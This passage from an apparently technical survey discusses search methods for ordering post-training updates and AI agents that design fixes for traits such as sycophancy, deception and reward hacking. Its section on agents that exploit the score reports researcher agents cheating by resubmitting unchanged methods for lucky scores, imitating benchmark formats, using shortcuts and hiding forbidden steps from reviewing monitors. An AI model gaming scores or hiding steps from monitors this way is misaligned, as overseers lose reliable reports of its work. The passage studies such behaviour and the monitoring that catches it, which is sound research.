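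Suppose a coding model cheats on 60% of its tasks by writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. On the other 40%, it tries honestly but always fails because the problems are too hard. The designer can use up to two of three updates: SFT on admitting failure, SFT on worked solutions to similar problems, and RL that gives a reward of 1 for an honest solution that passes and 0 for anything else.

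| Sequence | Cheating |
|---|---|
| Start | 60% |
| Admitting failure | 40% |
| Worked solutions | 60% |
| RL | 60% |
| Admitting failure, then worked solutions | 40% |
| Admitting failure, then RL | 40% |
| Worked solutions, then RL | 8% |

RL alone fails because every response earns 0. Training on worked solutions first doesn't change how often the model cheats, but some of its honest attempts now pass. If 15% of all responses are honest passes, 48% of groups of four contain both rewarded and unrewarded responses, so RL can learn from them. Greedy search misses this sequence because it picks the update for admitting failure first, then stops at 40% because neither remaining update helps.

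Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, describe a related effect for task performance. In their model, an RL episode consists of T decisions and earns a reward only if all of them are right, so a learner that gets each decision right with probability P learns from a fraction P^T of its episodes. With six decisions, raising P from 0.5 to 0.8 raises that fraction from 1.6% to 26%. SFT beforehand shortened the initial period in which RL made little progress, both in this model and in a 1-billion-parameter language model learning school mathematics. SFT also improved accuracy directly in their model, so a greedy search might still have chosen it. The coding example is harder for a greedy search because the benefit of the first step doesn't show up in the trait's rate.

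Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several checkpoints at each step. In the pseudocode below, W is the number of checkpoints kept, K is the maximum sequence length, and F is the number of finalists.

```
start.used = []
beam = [start]
passed = []
repeat K times:
    children = []
    for node in beam:
        for update in candidates not in node.used:
            child = train(node.checkpoint, update)   # empty optimiser
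            child.used = node.used + [update]
            measure child.r                          # trait rate
            measure child.a[j] for every ability j
            measure child.o[i] for every off-target trait i
            save child and add it to children
    add to passed every child within the strict limits
    usable = children within the loose limits
    if usable is empty: stop
    beam = the W - 1 usable children with the lowest r,
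           plus the other usable child with the most
           prompts on which RL rewards differ
return the F members of passed with the lowest r
```

The strict limits are the tolerances ε_j and δ_i from the formal problem. The loose limits, which might allow twice as much, are useful because a later update can repair damage, as instruction training partly did for web search in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

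The last place in the beam is for a checkpoint that prepares the model for RL. In the coding example, this would be the checkpoint trained on worked solutions. That training doesn't reduce cheating, so a search that ranked checkpoints only by trait rate could easily drop this checkpoint. With five updates, three steps and a beam of three, the search takes 5 + 12 + 9 = 26 runs.

The system in *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) accepts an update to a model already in use only if the new version gets at most two test examples wrong that the old version got right. Counting individual examples catches losses that equal gains elsewhere would hide in an average. But the limit becomes stricter as the test set grows, since two errors are 2% of 100 examples but 0.2% of 1,000. With sampled responses, some examples would also change from right to wrong by chance, so a designer would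 need several responses to each.

### Random search, Bayesian optimisation and early stopping

Random search trains randomly chosen sequences. It doesn't assume that a good sequence starts with a good first step, and it can train all the sequences in parallel. With about as many runs as the 26 in the beam search, a designer could train nine random three-step sequences, which would have a 64% chance of including at least one of the best six among the 60. Any more complicated method should therefore have to beat random search with the same number of runs.

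Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next trial:

1. Train and test a few random sequences.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts a trait rate μ(s) for each untried sequence s, with an uncertainty σ(s).
3. Train the sequence with the lowest μ(s) − βσ(s), where β sets how much to favour uncertain options.
4. Add the result to the data and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

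For example, suppose the statistical model predicts 10% for one sequence, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and 14% for another, with an uncertainty of 8 points. With β = 1, their scores are 10 − 2 = 8 and 14 − 8 = 6. The designer tries the second sequence because, despite its worse prediction, it might turn out much better.

The statistical model, often a Gaussian process, needs a measure of how similar two candidates are. This is easy to define for learning rates, but for sequences the designer has to invent one, perhaps based on which updates two sequences share and which pairs of updates they put in the same order. A few dozen results are not much data for fitting such a model, so the method is probably more useful for tuning the settings within a sequence than for choosing its order.

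Chwa, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines*, use it in this way. Their system, AutoPipe, chooses one of six starting models and eight training settings, which gives 34,992 combinations, but SFT always comes before RL. It first learns from completed runs on other datasets which combinations tend to do best. On a new dataset, it then picks the combination c with the highest

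w_t s(c) + b_t + μ_t(c) + β_t σ_t(c).

Here s(c) is the score based on the earlier runs, and b_t corrects a general mismatch with the new dataset. μ_t(c) is the Gaussian process's estimate of the remaining correction, and σ_t(c) is the uncertainty of that estimate. The weight w_t falls during the search, so the earlier runs matter less as new results arrive.

Chwa and colleagues tested AutoPipe on ten medical reasoning datasets, treating each in turn as the new dataset and allowing a fixed number of trials. They compared it with random search, the established optimisation methods SMAC and BOHB, and settings recommended by a language model. AutoPipe performed about as well as methods that trained every trial to the end, while using a fraction of the computation on the new dataset. It also beat methods that relied only on earlier runs and methods that stopped trials early. But this comparison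 excludes the computation used for the completed runs that AutoPipe learned from, and a designer removing a trait for the first time would have no such runs.

AutoPipe also saves computation by stopping each trial early and predicting its final result. Successive halving is a simpler way to stop early. For example, the designer trains eight candidates for a quarter of the planned length, continues the best four to half length, and finishes only the best two. This takes as much computation as four full runs instead of eight.

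Chwa and colleagues warn, however, that early results may be only weakly related to the outcome after RL. An RL run that has not yet found responses worth rewarding looks the same as one that never will. Before stopping a run, the designer should check both whether the trait's rate has fallen and whether responses to the prompts have begun to earn different rewards.

### Tree search over checkpoints

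Beam search can't return to a checkpoint that it has dropped. Tree search can, because it keeps every checkpoint as a node and chooses where to continue each time. A common rule scores child c of node p as

Q(c) + C √( ln N(p) / N(c) ),

where Q(c) measures how good the results below c have been, N counts how often the search has visited a node, and C sets how much to favour less-explored branches. The search follows the highest score down the tree, trains a new child and updates the scores of the nodes above it. A promising branch therefore gets more runs, but the others remain available.

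*LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to RL. Each node is a training stage that starts from its parent's weights with a reset optimiser state. A language model reads the training curves, diagnoses problems, and suggests new settings and a checkpoint to continue from. Every 15 minutes, a second language model compares the current run with the best completed one and may stop the current run. It stopped 62% of runs early, saving an estimated 40–60% of the computation. If too few runs start from scratch, the system adds one that does, in case the initial settings were poor.

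The search covered settings such as the learning rate, sampling temperature, response length, and the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. For each of four tasks, it trained Qwen3-4B on up to 5,000 examples, with at most 16 search steps. The table compares the search's test accuracy with that of an experienced team's standard settings, the best of eight random settings, and a general-purpose AI agent that planned its own training runs.

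| Task | Original model | Standard settings | Random search | General agent | LLMZERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 16.9% | 33.0% | 39.4% | 37.0% | 40.5% |
| Biomedical questions | 31.6% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| Music theory | 51.4% | 65.8% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Mixed science | 53.6% | 53.2% | 55.8% | 56.6% | 58.5% |

LLMZERO came first on every task and beat a grid search over learning rate and adapter size by 6–15% in relative terms. However, its margins over the next-best method are small given that most of these scores, measured on 500 test questions, have a standard error of about two points. The search used between 4,159 and 10,013 GPU-hours per task, about as much as the random and grid searches. After eight search steps, it had reached only 37.4% on chemistry, less than the eight random runs.

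Training in several stages does seem to matter. When Fang and colleagues limited the search to single-stage training, music accuracy fell from 82.2% to 72.8%. In the best music sequence, the second stage used more cautious settings, and accuracy on the validation questions, which guided the search, fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. The third stage reversed most of the changes to the settings and raised validation accuracy to 83.0%. A greedy search that stopped at the first decline would have missed this sequence. But nobody tested the third stage's settings directly after the first stage, so the second stage may not have contributed anything.

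Some tasks may not need their own search. Fang and colleagues applied the four-stage music sequence unchanged to the other three tasks. It reached 41.3% on chemistry and 58.3% on mixed science, nearly the same as the sequences found for those tasks, but only 36.2% on biomedical questions, which was below the standard settings. A designer could therefore try a sequence that has worked on a similar problem, with little effort, before starting a new search.

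### Ranking many updates without training them

The Lie-Bracket Tournament orders a large set of updates using derivatives at the starting checkpoint. Sweeney built it from the bracket forecast for two updates.

Let g_i be the gradient of update i's loss, H_i its Hessian and g_E the gradient of the target loss, all at the starting checkpoint. The method computes one Hessian-vector product for each update,

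u_i = H_i g_E.

The preference for putting i before j is then

W_ij = g_j · u_i − g_i · u_j,

where a positive value means that i should go first. Adding up an update's preferences over all the others gives its score. If G is the sum of all the gradients and U is the sum of all the u_i, this score is

r_i = G · u_i − g_i · U,

so there is no need to compute every pair. The last step is to sort the updates from the highest score to the lowest.

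The two-weight example from earlier, with the target loss ½(y − 1)² and a third update C with the loss ½(x − y − 1)², shows how this works. At the start, the gradients of A, B and C are (−1, 0), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), and g_E is (0, −1). The Hessian-vector products are (0, 0), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), so G is (−3, 0) and U is (0, −2). The scores are 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, which gives the order B, A, C. With a learning rate of 0.1, this order is the best of the six. It ends with a target loss of 0.491, compared with 0.509 for the worst order, C, A, B, and 0.500 for the other four.

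Sweeney tested the idea on sets of three data sources by training in all six orders. One method added up the pairwise preferences for each complete order and picked the order with the best total. It found the best order in 87.5% of 200 trials, and one of the best two in 96%. The faster sorting method found the best order in 79%, compared with 17% for guessing.

For larger sets, Sweeney compared the chosen order with 500 random ones, training for one step on each source. With 56 school and university subjects, the chosen order beat 99.0–99.6% of the random orders. With 85 programming languages and Python as the target, it beat 99%. Longer training weakened the result. With five steps per source, the order chosen for 30 subjects beat 89–96% of random orders, and the one for 10 languages beat 86%.

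The baseline in these tests sorted the sources from the largest gradient to the smallest, and on the 56 subjects it did worse than 99% of random orders. To leading order, reversing a sequence reverses its advantage, because every W_ij changes sign. Sorting from the smallest gradient to the largest should therefore have done about as well as the tournament, without using second derivatives. The subject results therefore don't show that the tournament beats this simpler method. On the 85 languages, however, the largest-first baseline beat 69% of random orders, so neither direction is reliable in general.

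A percentile also doesn't show how much lower the loss is, and with one step per source the differences may be tiny. For removal, the method is further limited because it orders all the updates without choosing which to leave out, and it needs a separate set of Hessian-vector products for each ability or off-target trait. Five updates and five such targets require only 25 products, which take far less compute than a training run, but the five rankings may disagree. The pairwise forecast's poor results with AdamW are another concern. For updates that run for hundreds of steps, a designer might use the ranking to decide which children to train first, but not to reject any without training.

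### Agents that search over whole training recipes

Pioneer Agent searches more broadly than LLMZERO. A language model chooses the training data, the settings and the form of the example answers, such as whether they include reasoning. Each node of the search is a complete attempt, and a new attempt can combine ideas from different branches. On a set of science questions, Llama-3.2-3B's score first rose from 5.3% to 61.3%. A separate branch that trained on written reasoning reached 68.6%. The sixth attempt combined reasoning examples from a stronger model with more data and reached 72.6%, and five further attempts did worse.

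Across eight tasks, the system improved on the original models by between 1.6 and 83.8 points. The larger gains are harder to interpret. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions started at 5.3%, far below guessing, so much of that improvement came from learning to answer in the right format. A test more relevant to removal used seven sets of simulated user records containing mistakes. The system improved or maintained performance on all seven, while simply retraining on the records lowered it by up to 43 points. Atreja and colleagues allowed each search up to 24 hours of computing time.

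In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent written procedures and tools for preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. For each combination of four small base models and seven benchmarks, the agent had ten hours on one GPU to improve the model's score. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the trained models averaged 26.94, compared with 23.21 when the agent had only a command line. With the weaker DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the procedures and tools raised the average from 12.13 to 19.58. The base models averaged 7.53 before training, and their developers' own instruction-tuned versions averaged 51.14.

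In one set of this work's runs, the agent with the full tools evaluated 111 trained models and kept seven as improvements. Without the tools for planning and recording experiments, it evaluated 30 and kept two. A designer planning a removal should expect most trials to fail and should record why each one did.

All four systems optimise task performance. To use one to remove a trait, a designer would have to replace the task score with a measure of how often the trait appears, and test every ability and off-target trait at each node. Pioneer Agent's cap on new errors covers only part of this testing, because a model can keep all its correct answers and still become more flattering. The search would also have to cover different choices. LLMZERO varies the settings of one kind of training on one task, and AutoPipe keeps SFT before RL, so neither searches over the order of, for instance, an update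 against flattery and one against cheating. Anthropic's alignment agents, covered in the next section, work on unwanted behaviour directly.

Searching also makes errors in the judge more dangerous, because a search over 85 sequences is more likely than a single attempt to find a sequence that scores well because of those errors. This is another reason to keep one judge out of the design process.

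### The best measured sequence is partly lucky

Even with a perfect judge, a search tends to make its winner look too good. Suppose that all 85 sequences leave the trait at a true rate of 5%, and that the designer tests each on 200 independent prompts. A typical test finds about ten cases, give or take three. But the designer picks the sequence with the fewest, and the expected lowest count is

Σ_{k=0}^{199} [P(X > k)]^85,

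where X is the number of cases in one test, which follows a binomial distribution with 200 trials and a probability of 5%. The sum is about 3.4, so the winner will on average measure 1.7%, even though it is no better than the rest. In about nine searches out of ten, the winner would measure 2% or less.

Larger tests reduce the error but don't remove it. With 1,000 prompts per sequence, the winner's measured rate would still average about 3.4%. The bias is smaller when some sequences really are better than others, because luck then has less effect on which one wins. Testing every sequence on the same prompts also makes their errors more alike, but the search may then select a sequence that happens to do well on those prompts.

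This effect would help explain a gap in the results for LLMZERO. Its chosen music sequence scored 87.0% on the validation questions but 82.2% on a separate test set. The mixed-science sequence fell from 64.0% to 58.5%, though the biomedical one rose slightly, from 42.0% to 42.6%. In one stage of the mixed-science sequence, the validation score rose while the test score fell. Selection is probably not the only cause, because in a smaller experiment a standard training run without any search also fell, from 52.0% to 44.0%, while the chosen model fell from 73.5% to 61.5%. Fang and colleagues took the accuracies in their main comparison from the separate test set, so selection does not inflate them.

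The remedy is to keep some prompts out of the search. After testing all 85 sequences on 200 prompts each, the designer could test the best five on 1,000 new prompts each, adding 5,000 responses to the 17,000 already collected. If all five have a true rate of 5%, each will measure about 5% on average. Picking the lowest of the five brings back a little of the bias, since its expected result is 4.2%. The reported rate should therefore come from a third set of prompts, used only for the final winner. The ability and off-target scores need the same treatment, because the search also favours sequences that met those limits by luck.

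Testing on new prompts measures how good a particular checkpoint is, which is enough for a developer who plans to release that checkpoint. A developer who wants to reuse the sequence must also rerun it from the start with new random seeds, because the first run may have been unusually successful. The retraining test is practical for five sequences but not for all 85. The designer should run it before making the final choice, because the sequence with the lowest rate may not be the one whose removal lasts longest.

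## AI agents that design and test fixes

The search systems described so far optimise task scores. In 2026, two projects in an Anthropic fellowship programme instead used AI agents to remove unwanted behaviour. The first, A3, fine-tunes a model against one trait at a time. The second also lets agents invent the training method. Neither searches over the order of several updates, but both could supply a designer with candidate updates. The evidence below concerns behaviours, except for an earlier study of research agents that measured task performance.

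### A3: from one bad response to a fine-tuned model

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an Automated Alignment Agent that works in four steps and needs only one example of an unwanted trait, consisting of a user's query and the model's bad response.

1. A language model explains how the query led to the bad response. This explanation becomes the first hypothesis, a description of a category of queries likely to trigger the trait.
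2. The agent proposes more hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an earlier one. For each, it generates 20 queries that should trigger the trait and 20 harmless counterparts. Before proposing more, it looks at how often the model failed on the earlier queries and how often it was overly defensive on the harmless ones.
3. It assigns 70% of the data to training, 20% to validation and 10% to a final test. The training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses, while the final test uses clearly different ones, such as the most complicated.
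4. It trains a LoRA adapter with SFT on a mixture of triggering queries, harmless queries and ordinary conversations. It then reads the results of all its attempts so far and chooses new settings, including the learning rate, the share of ordinary conversations and the weight of each hypothesis.

The harmless counterparts guard against overcorrection. For sycophancy, the user rejects a correct answer in the triggering query and rightly points out a mistake in its counterpart. A model that never backs down would pass the first test but fail the second.

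The goal was to fail on fewer than 5% of triggering queries and lose no more than 1% on ability tests, with as few overly defensive answers as possible. The agent ran a fixed ten rounds of data generation and 30 fine-tuning attempts, rather than stopping at the first success. Each attempt was an alternative single update to the same model, not a stage in a sequence.

On Qwen-2.5-7B, A3 lowered the failure rate for all three traits tested: sycophancy, political bias and compliance with nested jailbreaks, which combine several tricks in one query to extract harmful answers. For sycophancy, the failure rate on the final test was 5.3%, just above the target, and the model was overly defensive on 1.1% of harmless queries. When the agent put 20 chosen examples in the prompt instead of training the model, the failure rate was 35%.

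Zhang and colleagues report that A3 also beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, and random mixtures of the same data. The random mixtures were at a disadvantage because they used one fixed group of settings and five proportions of triggering queries, while A3 had 30 attempts. A stronger baseline for nested jailbreaks generated ten times as many queries as it needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst responses, and trained on corrected answers. The resulting model still failed on 12.7% of the final test.

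The improvement was less complete on tests built by others. The sycophancy rate on an established benchmark fell from 68.0% to 42.0%, and the score on a political neutrality benchmark rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell by half a point. The two sycophancy tests measure different things, but the gap between 5.3% and 42.0% suggests that A3 mostly removed the form of sycophancy it had generated data for, giving in when a user disputes a fact.

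Llama-3.1-8B was harder to repair. The fixed settings that worked for Qwen cut Llama's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this drop by devoting 85% of the training to ordinary conversations, but the sycophancy failure rate then fell by only slightly more than two points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers who face such forgetting should put safety data into the general post-training mixture instead of adding a stage afterwards. That advice would favour a single mixed stage over a sequence of stages, but they did not compare the two.

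### Ten traits and about 1,600 attempts

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents much more freedom, letting them choose the training objective as well as the data and settings. The researchers covered ten traits, which they call alignment failures, and treated each in a separate model. They later repeated the training on a larger model, whose relative size is given in the last column of the table.

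| Trait | Behaviour to remove | Model | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Saying what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 1.8× |
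| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly | Phi-4-mini | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | 2× |
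| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 2× |

The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each trait. If a benchmark's score is s before training and s′ after it, and a perfect score is 1, the share of the gap closed is

c = (s′ − s) / (1 − s).

When the score is one minus the trait's rate, closing 82% of the gap would reduce a rate of 50% to 9%. The figure in the table is the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark, (c₁c₂…c_n)^(1/n), which penalises uneven progress. Closing 90%, 90% and 10% on three benchmarks gives 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the figure is zero.

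For each trait, four "librarian" agents first surveyed the literature. Five researcher agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours or until the scores levelled off. In each round, a researcher agent:

1. reads the survey, a memory file of its own attempts and a shared leaderboard;
2. chooses a method and describes it in a short paper, before there are any results;
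3. submits the code to monitoring agents, which reject it if it uses benchmark data, copies answers from a stronger model or does something the paper doesn't describe;
4. trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU;
5. sends the weights to a separate evaluator, then posts the score and code for the other agents.

About 1,600 attempts at half an hour each amount to about 800 GPU-hours of training, less than a fifth of what LLMZERO used on the task that took the fewest. This excludes evaluation and running the agents, which costs about $4 an hour per agent.

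An attempt also had to pass three ability tests: general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and following instructions (IFEval). The evaluator rejected a model if its 95% confidence interval on any test lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, this rule catches only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning models all did worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the reward-hacking fix also lowered mathematics accuracy by 10 points. The claim in Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities is therefore too strong. A model given several such updates in sequence could lose a lot of ability even if each update passed the tests.

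### How well the fixes generalised

For each trait, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The researchers then used the scores on these benchmarks to choose one of the leading methods, and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model generates scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour from another. Audits of one, three and five turns showed improvement for almost every trait.

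Improvements in Petri could differ greatly in size from those on the benchmarks. Petri scores each conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. In three-turn audits, the prompt-injection fix lowered the average from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to a perfect 1. The deception fix lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, even though it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard scored 5.4, no worse than the winner. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for only two traits, but it suggests that late gains on a leaderboard may bring little benefit outside the benchmarks.

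Using several benchmarks seems important. When one team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there and 69% on the hidden benchmark, but on two others it closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%. In similar experiments with jailbreaks, the winning methods brought almost no average improvement on tests the agents hadn't optimised for.

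The methods also worked on larger models. For deception, the example in the report's opening figure, the researchers went from a 2-billion to a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, a 4.5-fold increase. The 4.7-fold increase in the headline claim is the largest of the ten and comes from the power-seeking tests, where they went from Llama-3.2-3B to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. They trained each larger model with the same method, so a designer would have to run the update again at the new size. All the larger models were still small by commercial standards.

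### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten traits. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven traits, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, the six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85% over several runs. The best human idea was much closer to the agents' best method, which performed 20% better according to Anthropic.

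The researchers do not consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not see results and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so selection inflates it. The scoring rule further disadvantaged the people, since an idea that helps on two benchmarks but not on a third gets zero, and only the agents could notice and fix this. The fairest conclusion is that agents can test many ideas cheaply. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference in 30 paired runs.

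### Two winning methods

The deception fix for Gemma-2-2B trains the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. Asked neutrally, the model says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. It may change its answer if the user offers a tip for hearing something else, or if it has to continue a passage that already names Sydney. Chen and colleagues describe how the winning method builds its training data:

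- It collects the model's own answers to neutral questions, then pairs pressured versions of the questions with those answers.
- It places a false statement in a passage and trains the model to correct it. An otherwise identical passage contains a true statement, which the model learns to accept. The model therefore can't succeed by contradicting everything.
- It sometimes adds a harmless formatting instruction where the pressure would be, with an answer that obeys it, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore all added text.
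- It includes ordinary instructions to preserve other abilities.

A single SFT run passes over these 2,000 to 2,600 examples once and trains a small adapter on the model's attention layers. The best human idea for reducing deception used the same basic approach of one update on mixed data.

The sycophancy fix for Qwen3.5-2B uses a different training objective. Activation steering first shifts the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy as it answers. Training then distils the steered model into the unsteered one. Steering changes no weights, so this is again a single update after a preparatory step.

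Further searches on the same model show how much the objective contributed. When the agents could use only SFT, with any data they could construct, they closed at most 4.5% of the gap. This maximum rose to 18.7% when they could also match the outputs of a frozen copy of the model, and to 26.4% without restrictions. Each figure comes from one search, but a designer who varied only the data here would have missed most of the improvement. The recipe resembles the suppress-then-distil method of Lee and colleagues, except that the student keeps its original weights, so it lacks the fresh start that made relearning slow in their experiments.

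The rules allowed an attempt to contain several training stages, but the study doesn't compare different orders. The short time limit discouraged RL, which was the main method in only two of 1,601 attempts. An easy next experiment would be to combine the fixes for sycophancy, prompt injection and reward hacking in different orders, since all three were developed on Qwen3.5-2B. Testing all 15 sequences of one, two or three fixes would take 15 training runs, or about eight GPU-hours, if sequences that start the same way share checkpoints. Where a method trains on the model's own answers, each run would need to collect new ones from its starting checkpoint.

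### Removing ten traits from one model

In the ten separate experiments, the agents were scored only on the trait they were trying to fix, so these runs don't show whether the other nine changed. To address this, Chen and colleagues ran two more searches, on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, that used Petri to score ten traits at once. Only some of these traits were among the first ten. The new ones include encouraging emotional reliance and helping with self-harm. For each model, twelve agents worked for a week with eight H100 GPUs each, or about 16,000 GPU-hours if all were in constant use.

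With C as the set of traits that improved and c_i as the share of the gap closed on trait i, the combined score was

(|C| / 10) × (∏_{i∈C} c_i)^(1/|C|).

The best accepted models scored 21.6% on GLM and 38.7% on Qwen. The average Petri rating over the ten traits fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on GLM and from 6.54 to 4.30 on Qwen. All ten traits improved in 116 of the 340 models scored in the GLM search and in 141 of the 227 in the Qwen search. The most common setback was greater help with harmful tasks, which occurred in 135 of the GLM models and 51 of the Qwen models. Few of these setbacks were statistically significant.

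The researchers conclude that fixing one of these traits did not measurably worsen another. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a search that measures all ten traits can find updates that improve them together. Because every attempt targeted the combined score, the results don't show how an update against flattery alone would affect the other nine.

The clearer conflict was with helpfulness. The search rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. This rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on GLM and 84 of the 90 on Qwen. One rejected GLM model had a combined score of 48.0%, more than twice that of the best accepted model, and the search would have selected it without a separate measure of refusals.

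A third experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some initial alignment training, and Sonnet could design only the data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet's best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the comparison overstates the small dataset's efficiency, because Sonnet optimised for the same ten-trait audit used for the final score, while production training has to cover much more.

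### The missing test of later training

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive RL on other tasks. This is the study's most important gap for anyone designing a sequence, because a developer may well want to train for coding or mathematics after removing a trait. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on ordinary reasoning problems brought back some cheating. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study chose methods by their immediate scores, so the search did not favour durable ones.

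The winning updates are also small. A long RL run may well overwrite one pass over 2,600 examples, though a small update that changes the right behaviour might last. A retraining test on the ten finished models and some lower-ranked ones would help determine whether the updates last.

### Agents that exploit the score

An agent that optimises a score may find ways to raise it without solving the problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that this happened when nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The score was how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak teacher and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% after five more days.

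Some agents took shortcuts. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. In a coding task, another was supposed to predict whether programs were correct but ran them against tests instead. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Even a method that succeeds without shortcuts can depend on its test conditions. The best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

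The August study found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it imitated the format of a benchmark in the training data, and in eight, it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a resubmission that scored higher by chance, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported winner.

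Several safeguards made cheating harder. The agents could not read the hidden test data, which was stored under a separate user account, and the evaluator returned only overall scores. The monitors approved one exact version of the code, so any edit required a new review. Each agent described its method before seeing the result, so it could not invent a justification afterwards. After each run, another monitor searched the full record, including the agent's written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious.

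The 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that these monitors caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that they caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. Planting known examples of cheating in the records would measure how many the monitors miss. Resubmission needs a different check because the code can be entirely legitimate. Retesting the leading methods with new prompts and seeds would expose a lucky score. Anthropic also recommends that people inspect both the results and the methods, which is feasible for ten winners even if it isn't for 1,600 attempts.

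## How removed traits return under later training

A removed trait can return when someone trains the model further, even on unrelated data. Researchers have proposed three explanations. The removal may have changed only the opening words of each response, it may have hidden an ability that is still in the weights, or the model may be reverting towards what it learned in its much larger earlier training. More than one can apply to the same model, but they suggest different tests and remedies. The evidence below on refusals, emergent misalignment and following hints concerns behaviours, while the evidence on methods that simulate retraining concerns a skill and a body of knowledge.

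### Removals that change only the opening words

Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, and called such alignment shallow (recounted in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). An invented example shows why a shallow removal is fragile. Suppose a model opens its answers to harmful requests with a refusal 98% of the time and with "Sure" the other 2%. It gives harmful help after 90% of "Sure" openings and never after a refusal, so its overall rate of harmful help is 0.02 × 0.9 = 1.8%. If later training on obliging conversations raises the share of "Sure" openings to 50%, the rate rises to 45%, even though the model continues each opening exactly as before.

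A designer can check whether a removal is shallow by writing the first words of the model's response and measuring how often the trait appears in the rest. The removal is shallow if the trait is rare in normal responses but common after these supplied openings. PEARL, whose removals usually lasted longest, trains the model on such openings.

### Abilities that stay in the weights

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, removed a behaviour and then restored it, with ten examples each time. They started with Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resisted every request in a set of harmful instructions. After ten passes over examples that gave the model a new, absolutely obedient identity, it resisted none of the requests. They then paired ten other harmful instructions with refusals written by the original model and trained for another ten passes.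 The model again resisted about 99% of the requests.

This alone doesn't prove that the tendency to refuse had survived, because ten examples might also teach refusal to a model that had never learned it. An experiment on facts better distinguishes surviving knowledge from new learning. Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model from random weights on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it for 62,500 steps to answer questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

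To find out whether the model still knew the old facts, the researchers took checkpoints from this run, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and was still 96% for the last one. The retraining didn't include the test answers, so the model must have kept them. It had lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the task, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting.

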